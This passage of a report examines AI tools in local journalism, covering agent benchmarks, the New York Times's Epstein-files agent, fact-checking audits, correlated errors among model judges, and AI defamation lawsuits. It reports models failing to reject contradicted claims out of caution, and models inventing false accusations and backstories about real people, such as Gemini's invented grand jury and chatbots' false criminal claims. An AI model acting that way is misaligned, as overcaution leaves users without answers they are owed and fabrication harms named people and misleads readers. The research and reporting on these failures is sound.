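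The models also focused on building plans and permits, the main subject of the golf course documents, and neglected other material that might have been valuable. That is a weakness in a tool for finding leads, because the interesting document is often the one that doesn't belong with the others. These models are more than a year old, and newer small ones are probably better.

### An assignment from an editor

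*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task closer to a reporter's whole assignment. An editor at a Connecticut news outlet wants a front-page story about lead in drinking water and children's health. The agent receives her email, a spreadsheet of water tests, a state report on lead poisoning, a factsheet about the water crisis in Newark and notes from an interview with a doctor. It must find two more documents on federal websites, then write a two-page pitch, build a workbook comparing the data, and log at least fifteen facts with their sources.

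The files contain the kinds of traps reporters meet. The doctor says referrals rose by 30% after the state changed its definition of lead poisoning, but the state's figures show a rise of about 66% in cases between 2022 and 2023. Federal data for 2017 suggest that 5.6% of Connecticut children had high lead levels, but only 1,666 children were tested that year. A stricter federal standard for water is final but not yet in force. The biggest problem for the editor's idea is that the state's inspectors had not identified water as the hazard in any home they investigated.

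Eight checks, worth 60 points in total, determine the score. Most of them combine several requirements, and an agent must meet all of them to get any points for that check. According to the JobBench website, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex did best on this task with 47%, which means passing four of the eight checks. Claude Opus 4 scored 43%, the much newer Opus 4.6 scored only 20%, and several other models scored zero. The older Claude model's higher score suggests that one task is not enough to rank models.

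The all-or-nothing grading is harsh, because one wrong figure can cancel a nearly perfect table, but it is defensible, because a front-page story with one wrong figure needs a correction. The scores are also out of date, since they only cover models up to spring 2026. *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*, from ACTION, a research institute that helped build the benchmark, notes that Meta later reported the top overall result for its Muse Spark 1.1. Nobody seems to have published late-2026 scores for the reporter's task itself.

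The answer key contains a mistake that a good reporter would catch. One column in the water spreadsheet shows whether readings exceeded the federal action level of 15 parts per billion. It is marked "Yes" for Hartford in 2024, although the readings were 11.8 and 10.4. The key requires the agent to list those readings as below 15, but it also requires the agent's workbook to reflect the column. An agent might therefore have lost six points for telling the editor that the column was wrong, even though that would have been better journalism.

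In this task, the editor had already chosen the story. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes that choice itself, starting from a dataset and producing a finished article. Lin and colleagues compared its work with 18 published articles by professional journalists, using 53 human judges among other measures. The system was strong on transparency, because it links nearly every number to the line of code or the source behind it. The journalists were clearly better at choosing an angle. The links let a reader trace a claim but, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, don't establish that it is true.

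For a payment ledger, having the model write and run code to calculate totals is still much safer than having it estimate them. But this wouldn't have prevented the ammunition error, because code can correctly add up the wrong rows.

### The Epstein Files Engine

On January 30, 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of records about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that the New York Times built to search them. This agent is the largest documented case of the newsroom-tool arrangement.

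The agent turns a question into database queries. For example, a reporter might type a person's name and ask what unreported information the files contain about them. The model writes one query to find pages of the release that contain the name or a variant of it, another to search the Times's archive, and a third to search other news organisations' headlines about Epstein. It then assembles the records the database returns into a report that links to the pages and includes a section on earlier coverage.

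Unlike retrieval-augmented generation, a database query can return every page that contains a name, which matters when the revealing mention is on the four-hundredth page. But the queries that Nguyen and colleagues reproduce search for exact text, so they would miss a page where the scanning software had misread the name.

A collection of millions of pages also contains many copies. The Times wrote software that compares the wording and appearance of pages and flags near-duplicates, so that reporters don't mistake an old document for a new one. In a later check, the software caught about 86% of true duplicates, but only 28% of the pages it flagged were duplicates. It had flagged about 630,000 pages, so about 450,000 of them were probably not duplicates.

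Nguyen and colleagues point out that the wrongly flagged pages can be useful, since some are copies of a document with different words blacked out, and one copy may show a name that is blacked out in another. But their example query leaves out flagged pages, so a reporter who used it could miss such a copy unless she searched the flagged pages separately. For a town with forty files, a reporter can skip this step.

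Reporters got access to the agent on February 9, and by mid-June more than 100 journalists had asked it 4,500 questions. The work produced about 60 targeted reports, mostly on individual people, and at least 20 contributed to published stories on subjects from finance to sports. Reporters also used the agent to build timelines, look for unreported payments and search for coded language. In one case it tried to identify the author of an anonymous document from the writing style, which is a risky basis for naming anyone.

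The Times told its reporters not to trust statistical claims, to treat the agent's reports as fallible, and to verify every finding against the cited documents and add original reporting. Most leads failed the newspaper's checks, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Many of the questions that led nowhere concerned living people and unproven allegations.

So the 20 stories are stronger evidence for the software and reporters working together than for the software alone, since reporters rejected the other leads. Nguyen and colleagues, who built the software, had no comparison group, and a newsroom the size of the Times would have found some of these stories without it. The speed is stronger evidence for the software, because a reporter new to the subject could get, within minutes, a cited summary of what the files contained about someone and what was already public.

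### What a town without a newsroom could reproduce

A town could reproduce most of the software. The Times ran its agent on LibreChat, a free chat program, and Hagar has published FieldGuide's code. Nguyen and colleagues say their design would work with other collections. A county's records are also far smaller than the Epstein files. A resident with a subscription to a strong model could already upload the forty files and ask for five leads, with a page reference for every claim and the name of whoever made the claim.

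Preparing the documents takes more work than the chat does. Several teams at the Times collected and cleaned the files, described the images and trained reporters to use the agent. A small county may release crooked scans of paper invoices. In the laptop test, badly scanned text sometimes kept the models from finding the right passage. Somebody would need to check a sample of the extracted figures against the originals before relying on any total.

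The archive would be harder to replace. The Times's agent could identify what was new for a reporter by searching the newspaper's past coverage. Where the local paper has closed, its old issues may exist only on microfilm, or may have disappeared with its website. That matters less for finding what is new, since almost anything in the files will be news to a county that has had no reporter for six years. But without an archive to show what is normal, a model can detect that the paving contract grew by a third, yet can't easily check whether every road contract in the county grows that much. Old audits, minutes and budgets could fill part of the gap if the county kept them.

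Checking the leads takes the most time. Nguyen and colleagues could not link about two of every three targeted reports at the Times to a published story. Suppose a model takes ten minutes to find five leads in a county's records, and each lead takes two days of calls and further requests to check. One person would need two working weeks to learn that perhaps one or two of them are stories.

This work therefore looks difficult for a site with a single editor. An editor who already approves thirty automated items a day doesn't have two weeks to spare, and would have to cut the daily output to investigate anything. An unsupervised site could keep producing leads but couldn't eliminate the bad ones, and publishing unchecked leads would mean printing suspicions about real people.

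A regional paper is in a better position. The Southern Illinoisan's three reporters can't routinely visit the outlying counties, but an agent could read each county's contracts and ledgers every month and send the reporters a short list. They would still ignore most of the list, but if one entry showed a paving company charging more for fewer miles, a reporter would have a reason to drive there.

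## Checking claims before publication

Language models are good at comparing a claim in a reporter's draft with a document they are given. They are less reliable when they have to find the evidence themselves, because a search mostly turns up what others have already published. In a county without reporters, that may be little more than the mayor's press releases.

### The steps, and how each can fail

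Suppose a draft contains this sentence: "The town ended last year with a $1.2 million surplus, its third in a row, after the mayor cut police overtime." The reporter splits it into four claims, each of which could be wrong on its own: the town had a surplus of $1.2 million, the two years before also ended in surplus, the mayor cut police overtime, and the cut helped to produce the surplus. The draft implies the last claim with the word "after" but doesn't state it.

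A model can list a draft's claims in seconds, but nobody checks a claim it leaves out, and that claim may be a single word. In 2025 Bay City News, a California news agency, tried using Google's Gemini to write short news items. One draft described taxi medallions, the permits that taxi owners buy, as "now-worthless." The editor thought this was legally risky and changed it to "devalued."

Next, the reporter ties each claim to a passage in a source document, such as the town's accounts. A model does this quickly too, and a script can confirm that any quoted words are in the document. When the model cites the wrong passage, the citation often still leads to a real page on the right subject. The page might give the council's budgeted surplus instead of the actual one, and an editor would have to open it to notice.

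The reporter then looks for an independent second source, meaning one that didn't get its information from the first. If the town's press release, the mayor's Facebook page and a local website all give the figure of $1.2 million, she may still have only one source, because the website probably copied the press release. A model can search for other sources and compare their wording, which exposes plain copying but not a thorough rewrite. If it misses the rewrite, the editor sees several links that seem to confirm the figure, even though the information in all of them came from town hall.

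Last, the reporter asks the mayor to respond to the claims. A model can draft the questions and email them. But if it then writes that the mayor did not respond, the email may simply have gone to an old address.

### Tests of models as fact-checkers

In the easiest kind of test, a model receives a claim and a document and decides whether the document supports the claim. The system in *GauntletScore* (2026), from November, splits each claim into parts and asks more than one independent reader a question about each part. It matched the best published checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for this task. Its developers finalized the system before running it on the test claims and ran each claim only once, so they couldn't have adjusted it to suit the answers.

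Drafts by the newest models still need checking. *GauntletScore* cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the latest models from four leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarizing a supplied document.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,913 claims from AI answers about misleading information on Japanese social media. The models scored lower when they had to find the relevant content in longer sources or in several sources. A town's audited accounts can easily run to a hundred pages, so these lower scores are probably a better guide to how models would perform on local reporting. The four open models in the test also did worse when they were shown the question and answer that a claim came from. This is a problem for newsrooms because a claim taken out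 of its paragraph may lose the date or name it depends on.

Strong models may also be too cautious. *LiveFact* (April 2026) tested them on false claims that the supplied evidence explicitly contradicted. They failed to reject 16.55% of these claims out of caution, and only 0.22% because of a hallucination. This is manageable if an editor treats "not enough information" as a reason to stop and check the claim, but an unsupervised site might treat it as permission to publish.

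Consumer chatbots have made the opposite error. When NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked them about false claims in the news in August 2025, they answered every prompt and got 35% wrong. A year earlier they had often declined to answer.

The largest test of political fact-checking is an older study by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. It tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2, on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. For each claim, the models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire," or answer that they didn't have enough information. The researchers scored them with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and wrongly applied ratings, and gives all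 six ratings equal weight.

Working from memory, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help Gemini, which rarely cited anything it had found. Results were best when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, with GPT-4o reaching 0.90.

That score is less impressive than it looks because the models mostly had to copy an answer that a journalist had already worked out. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and when the system fetched six summaries, the one for the claim in question was among them 98% of the time. Much of the benefit of web search probably also came from finding PolitiFact's verdicts, since the two GPT models with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the exact claim in 44% and 46% of their answers.

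DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it. Late-2026 models are presumably much better at searching for it, though nobody appears to have rerun the experiment with them. But they still can't find a fact-check of the mayor's surplus if no one has written one.

### Audits of chatbots' answers about news

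The most detailed recent audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tested six chatbots with web search on questions about the day's news. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to turn articles from six regional BBC services over two weeks in February 2026 into 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each about a specific detail such as a figure or a place.

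A smaller test used questions that each had one fact altered. For example, a BBC article credited a figure of 53% to one think tank, and the altered question credited it to another. A chatbot was marked right only if it rejected the mistake instead of picking 53%.

| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct when the question contained an error | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
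| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The scores on ordinary questions are high, and Suzgun and colleagues note that the best systems scored only about 60% on a similar test in 2022. But multiple choice makes the task easier. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%.

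The altered questions matter more for checking a draft, because a draft that contains a mistake is much like a question that contains one. An editor who asks "Why did the surplus reach $1.2 million?" has already told the model that there was a surplus. She would do better to ask what the town collected and spent. This part of the test used only 100 questions per model, and the paper calls the results suggestive. AI companies have since replaced all six models, so the exact percentages are out of date.

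Journalists who judge whole answers find more faults. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, according to the EBU's press release (2025).

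In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, excerpts from news articles and asked each tool to identify the article, its publisher, its date and its web address. The tools got more than 60% of the answers wrong, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. An editor can't use a tool that fails to identify the article it is quoting to check whether two sources are independent.

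More recent audits have had mixed results. In May 2026 the company Forum AI published a study of how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answered more than 3,100 news questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

In August, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions built on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots failed less often (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the falsehood. This is good evidence that chatbots can correct a lie about a famous event, for which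 they can presumably find plenty of reporting.

### Where nobody has reported the facts

Small-town claims are different. In Suzgun and colleagues' audit, more than 70% of the chatbots' errors came from the search. In 39% of errors, the chatbot found too little relevant information or none, and in another 33% it found a source on the same subject with different details. When a chatbot found the right source, it nearly always read it correctly.

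The searches that found too little tended to involve very local details, or people and organisations that few outlets cover. Accuracy in Hindi was only 79%, against 89–91% for the other languages, and the failures often involved incidents in villages or details of local administration. Asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, the chatbots answered 10–12%, based on English-language sources, whereas the BBC's Hindi article had reported 7%. A comparable error in the US might be answering a question about a town's budget with information about the county's.

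Suzgun and colleagues also found that chatbots did worse on local, transport and education stories, and not just in Hindi. They don't give separate accuracy figures for local questions, so the size of the gap is unknown. The BBC is unusually easy to find on the web, and the researchers expect lower scores for less prominent outlets. There is still no test with matched questions about, say, a town council and Congress, in counties with and without a newspaper.

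A checker may also be unable to tell whether a claim is true. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then compared a sample of the claims with Wikipedia and selected websites. The sources supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted about 1%, and could not settle the other 30.5%. If a site published every claim its checker failed to refute, it would let through nearly every false statement about a place that nobody covers.

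Websites that pretend to be local news can fill the gap. During the 2026 election campaign, NPR tested ChatGPT and found that it cited a network of these sites in 19 answers, about half the total (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, looks like a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories are about the same candidate. Google's products avoided promoting the network, so chatbots don't have to rely on these sites.

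NewsGuard found a similar pattern on both sides of politics. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports the results of NewsGuard's September audit of seven chatbots. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that resembled local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard built the prompts around twelve of these sites, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. The company also sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources. Still, a checker that mistakes a campaign site for a newspaper would count it as an independent source.

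Articles by other models create the same problem. An audit of 1,500 American newspapers, which Suzgun and colleagues cite, found that AI had written about 9% of new articles in whole or in part. This was more common at small local outlets, and the papers rarely disclosed it. A model might therefore "confirm" the mayor's claim of a surplus with an article that another model wrote from the mayor's press release.

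### The mayor's surplus

Suppose a site asks its model to check the claim that the town had a surplus of $1.2 million. The model searches the web and finds the press release, the mayor's Facebook post and an automated article. All three give the same figure, so the model marks the claim as supported and adds three working links. But it has only established that the mayor made the claim.

The town's audited accounts contain this summary of its general fund, which pays for most everyday services.

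| General fund | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 14.1 |
| Spending | 15.0 |
| Revenue minus spending | −0.9 |
| Transfer from the water fund | +1.3 |
| Sale of land | +0.8 |
| Change in fund balance | +1.2 |

The mayor's figure is in the last line. A model that searched only for "$1.2 million" would find it there and approve the claim again, this time citing an audited document. A strong model given the whole table and asked "Did the town collect more than it spent?" would very likely find that the town had spent $900,000 more than it collected. The town had covered the difference with money from water customers and land sales.

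Somebody first had to know that the accounts were a better source than the press release, and then obtain them. Towns often publish their audits many months after the year ends. Until then, an honest story would attribute the claim of a surplus to the mayor and add that nobody has audited the figures yet.

The reporter now has a better story, and she takes it to the mayor. He replies that the water fund makes this transfer every year to pay for billing staff it shares with the town. She finds similar transfers in the two previous audits, so the town would still have had a surplus of $400,000 without the land sale. A headline about a hidden deficit would have been wrong, even though that year's audited accounts seemed to support it.

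Checking the claim about police overtime requires payroll records, which the town probably hasn't posted, so it may take a public-records request. If the records show that overtime fell by $60,000, the mayor did cut it, but the cut explains very little of a $1.2 million surplus.

### Models that check other models

Developers often propose using a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. This costs very little and catches some of them, but it catches fewer when the two models tend to be wrong about the same things.

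Language models tend to make the same errors, and the best models seem to do this most. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to the same prompts. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means that errors coincide only by chance and 1 means that they always coincide. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

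Suppose two such models check the same 1,000 claims and each gets 80 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about six claims. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 49, so the second model would catch only about 31 of the first one's 80 errors.

Hossain and colleagues also express this as an equivalent number of independent judges. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the judges provide about as much independent information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) judges whose errors are uncorrelated. The three strong models were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten less capable judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5.

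Mixing strong models with weaker ones, which make different mistakes, raised the number of effective judges but didn't clearly improve accuracy. A majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On a harder set of questions about safety, a vote of the three strong models was right only 68% of the time, slightly worse than the average for a single one of them.

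Other researchers have also found that language models tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models also repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a different kind of AI judge.

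None of these experiments used claims from local news, so the exact rates may not carry over. Better models also won't make up for poor sources in local checking. If five models all read the mayor's press release accurately and have nothing else to check, all five will find the surplus reported there, whether or not it exists. A single model with the audited accounts would be a better check.

A second model is most useful when it gets different evidence from the first. One model could compare the draft with the press release while another checks the accounts for anything that conflicts with the draft. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing model judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, and a newsroom could build one from old stories, including those it had to correct. In a county whose paper has closed, someone would have to write the examples from scratch.

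### How long a person needs

From August to October 2025, Bay City News measured how long one of its editors took to write and check short items with Gemini. The editor gave Gemini calendar entries that the staff had already verified and asked for items of under 250 words, with extra context from the internet. Items about sports and community events usually took less than five minutes. Items about science and infrastructure took about ten minutes, and those about politics and court cases took at least ten.

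One entry announced a procedural court hearing involving a county sheriff. Gemini added a false backstory about confidential records, inmate deaths and a grand jury, and another editor spent more than eight minutes removing it. Overall, Bay City News found that Gemini saved little or no time once editors had checked its work. A newer model might invent less. Telling Gemini to leave out the extra context would probably have helped, but the item would then have contained little more than the court's announcement.

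More accurate drafts may make an editor less careful. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Can AI Tools Meet Journalistic Standards?*, Sean McGregor of the Digital Safety Research Institute compares AI in newsrooms to self-driving cars, because people find it hard to keep paying attention once a system works well enough. An editor who has approved 200 correct items in a row may skim the next one and miss that it mentions a grand jury that never existed.

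The editor in the single-editor arrangement had sixteen minutes for each item. If she spent ten of them checking a political story against the document it came from, she would have six left to find the town's audited accounts, read them and call the mayor.

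## Naming people: false statements and defamation

Language models make more mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones, and most people in local news are obscure. A person who is falsely accused can lose their job, and the outlet that published the accusation can be sued. No American court seems to have ordered anyone to pay damages for a false statement that a model wrote. But plaintiffs have mostly sued the companies that build the models, and a local outlet that published the same statement as news would have fewer defences.

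### Why models get people wrong

A model learns most of its facts in the first stage of training. It may read a senator's birthplace thousands of times, while the name of a county's deputy clerk may appear in one set of minutes or nowhere. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how rarely mentioned facts lead to errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage.

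Facts that appear only once in the training text indicate how many facts are missing from it. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can infer that the wood contains others she hasn't seen. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. The model can't work out a missing birthday from other facts about the person, but it has learned to produce text like its training text, which is full of confidently stated dates, so it gives a date anyway.

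Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives public meeting notes as an example of text whose facts may appear nowhere else. Local reporting depends heavily on such notes.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, is a better bet than admitting ignorance. The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

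This theory applies most directly to a model answering from memory. A model writing from the minutes can copy the clerk's name from them, but it may still fill in details they leave out, as Gemini did with the sheriff's court hearing.

Models also mix up people who appear in the same texts. In 2023 ChatGPT wrote that Brian Hood, the mayor of a rural shire in Australia, had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually helped to expose the bribery. Google's AI-written search summaries falsely stated that James Keene, an American author who once helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, had been sentenced to life in prison for murdering three women. Articles about each crime tend to name the innocent man too, which probably explains both mistakes. A local crime story might name a suspect, a victim, a witness, a detective and two lawyers, so a model could attach the charge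 to any of five wrong people.

### How often it happens

The error rates that developers publish mostly cover questions of all kinds, not just those about people. According to OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the claims made by the reasoning version of GPT-5 were wrong, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. AIgazine reports that 0.8% of claims made by the later GPT-5.2 were wrong, but that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The figures from the two tests aren't directly comparable, because the newer test gave GPT-5 an error rate of 1.1% rather than 4.5%.

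The two figures for GPT-5.2 are consistent. If a response contains seven claims and each has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the response has about a 5.5% chance of containing an error. An outlet's readers and lawyers will care more about the error rate per article than the rate per claim.

The newest models may do better, but it is hard to tell by how much. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in Fortune (2026), pointed out that the technical document released with GPT-6 Astra in September does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

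None of these rates is specific to people, but an older OpenAI test, PersonQA, asked about public figures without letting the models search the web. In April 2025, o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions, and the smaller o4-mini to 48%. Web search should greatly reduce such errors about a senator, but it may not help much with a deputy clerk. Martin Monperrus, a researcher who doesn't consider himself a public figure, tested a series of models on his own biography. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, made two false claims, while Claude Opus 4.5 made none. One man's biography can't establish a rate, but a newsroom could easily run the same test on twenty local officials.

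### One false claim in 200

Suppose, for illustration, that an automated outlet publishes 200 claims about named people a week, and that each has a 0.5% chance of being false. The chance that all 200 are true is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the outlet has about a 63% chance of publishing at least one false claim in any given week.

| Share of false claims that review catches | False claims published in a year | Chance of at least one in a week | Chance of at least one in a year |
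|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 5.2 | 10% | 99% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 1% | 41% |

Catching nine errors in ten would be hard for a single editor. If she spent an entire 40-hour week checking claims, she would have twelve minutes for each, and some require a phone call.

The table assumes that errors are independent, but they probably cluster. A model that confuses a witness with a suspect, for example, may write five false sentences about the witness in one article. Clustering would leave more weeks without errors but would not change the yearly total.

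Most false claims don't damage anyone's reputation. For example, the model may give a coach the wrong age or call a deputy clerk the clerk. If one false claim in ten is seriously damaging, an outlet whose editor catches 90% of errors would publish a seriously damaging claim about once every two years. A company that ran the same operation in all 238 news deserts would publish about 124 a year.

Reporters make mistakes too. In a 2005 study of 14 newspapers, Scott Maier of the University of Oregon asked people cited in local stories to check the stories for accuracy, and they found errors in 61%. So a model doesn't have to be error-free to match a real newsroom. Still, a reporter who phones the man she is about to accuse will usually find out if she has the wrong man.

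### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, though the details vary by state. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that under Delaware law, the statement must be defamatory, refer to the plaintiff, reach someone else who would understand it as defamatory, and cause injury. Lawyers call reaching someone else "publication," and one reader can be enough.

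The plaintiff also has to show that the publisher was at fault. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove actual malice, which means the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Public figures, such as well-known activists, have to prove it too. Both need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. In most states, a private person only has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

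In the paving story, the county chairman would have to prove actual malice. The owner of the paving company and a resident who spoke at the meeting would probably only have to prove negligence. The people models have the least information about therefore tend to have the easiest cases to win.

Reporters who cover courts and councils rely heavily on the fair report privilege, a defence for fair and accurate accounts of official records and proceedings. Suppose police write in a report that a school's treasurer took $4,000. In most states an outlet may write, "According to a police report, the treasurer took $4,000," even if the police are wrong. If it writes, "The treasurer took $4,000," it makes the accusation itself and may lose the privilege.

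That is attribution drift, which was common in the test on documents about TikTok. An outlet could require every accusation to be attributed to its source in the same sentence and use software to flag any that aren't.

An outlet can lose the privilege in other ways. If a summary reports the charge but omits that prosecutors dropped it, the account may not be fair. If it names the witness as the suspect, the account isn't accurate. The privilege also probably doesn't cover what a commissioner says in the corridor after the meeting.

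Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, such as readers' comments, but not for text that the site helped to create. A model's summary is hard to describe as somebody else's post. Google didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit, and it assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that text written by an AI can be defamatory.

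### A journalist who didn't believe the answer

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought one of the earliest American defamation cases over a chatbot's output. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money, but the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

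Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost on May 19, 2025. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on his law blog, that the judge rejected the claim on three separate grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read repeated warnings. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or acted with actual malice. Third, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

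Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would make mistakes. The judge replied that this reasoning would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters offered no expert to contradict him. Goldman considers the case so weak that it reveals little about how courts will treat stronger ones.

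### A company that lost customers

Wolf River Electric, which installs solar panels in Minnesota, has a stronger case. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land, former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued Wolf River. The company alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, generated the false claim and cited pages that didn't mention such a lawsuit.

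Wolf River filed its own suit against Google in March 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive assured him that Google was wrong. Wolf River estimates its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The court hasn't tested these estimates.

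Eugene Volokh, the law professor who writes the blog, points out that the company appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. If so, it would need to prove only negligence. But no judge has ruled on whether Google was negligent. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline to move it to federal court.

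A false story in a local outlet could harm a business in the same way. A plumber in a small town may depend on a few hundred households, and one story about an invented lawsuit could reach most of them.

### An activist who had already complained

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI tools repeatedly generated accusations that he had committed crimes, including sexual assault and shooting a man in the leg. Some answers described him abusing an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Google doesn't argue that any of the accusations are true.

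Starbuck had warned Google. He complained on X about an earlier Google chatbot in December 2023 and February 2024, then wrote to the company on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements in his suit date from after those letters.

On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck hadn't shown who received the statements, hadn't shown actual malice, and hadn't alleged the damages required in Tennessee, where he lives. Adams found his allegations sufficient for now. Two people had asked Starbuck whether the accusations were true, Google had apparently ignored his letters, and he described serious emotional distress.

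At this stage, Delaware lets a claim proceed if success is merely conceivable. Adams even accepted for now that a Google chatbot might have been right when it "admitted" that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that Google had engineered it to harm him. A chatbot has no obvious source for either statement. When Starbuck sued, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) dismissed such admissions as evidence, but suggested that Google's failure to act after his complaints might be enough to show actual malice.

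Conservative activist Starbuck, who is suing Google for defamation by its AI, had earlier brought and dropped a similar case against Meta (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to PPC Land.

### A search result that looks like a fact

Keene sued Google over four AI Overviews from May and June 2025, including the one about the three murders. Each overview cited a Wikipedia page that didn't contain the false statement. He complained three times, and he says Google apologized each time and blamed its AI.

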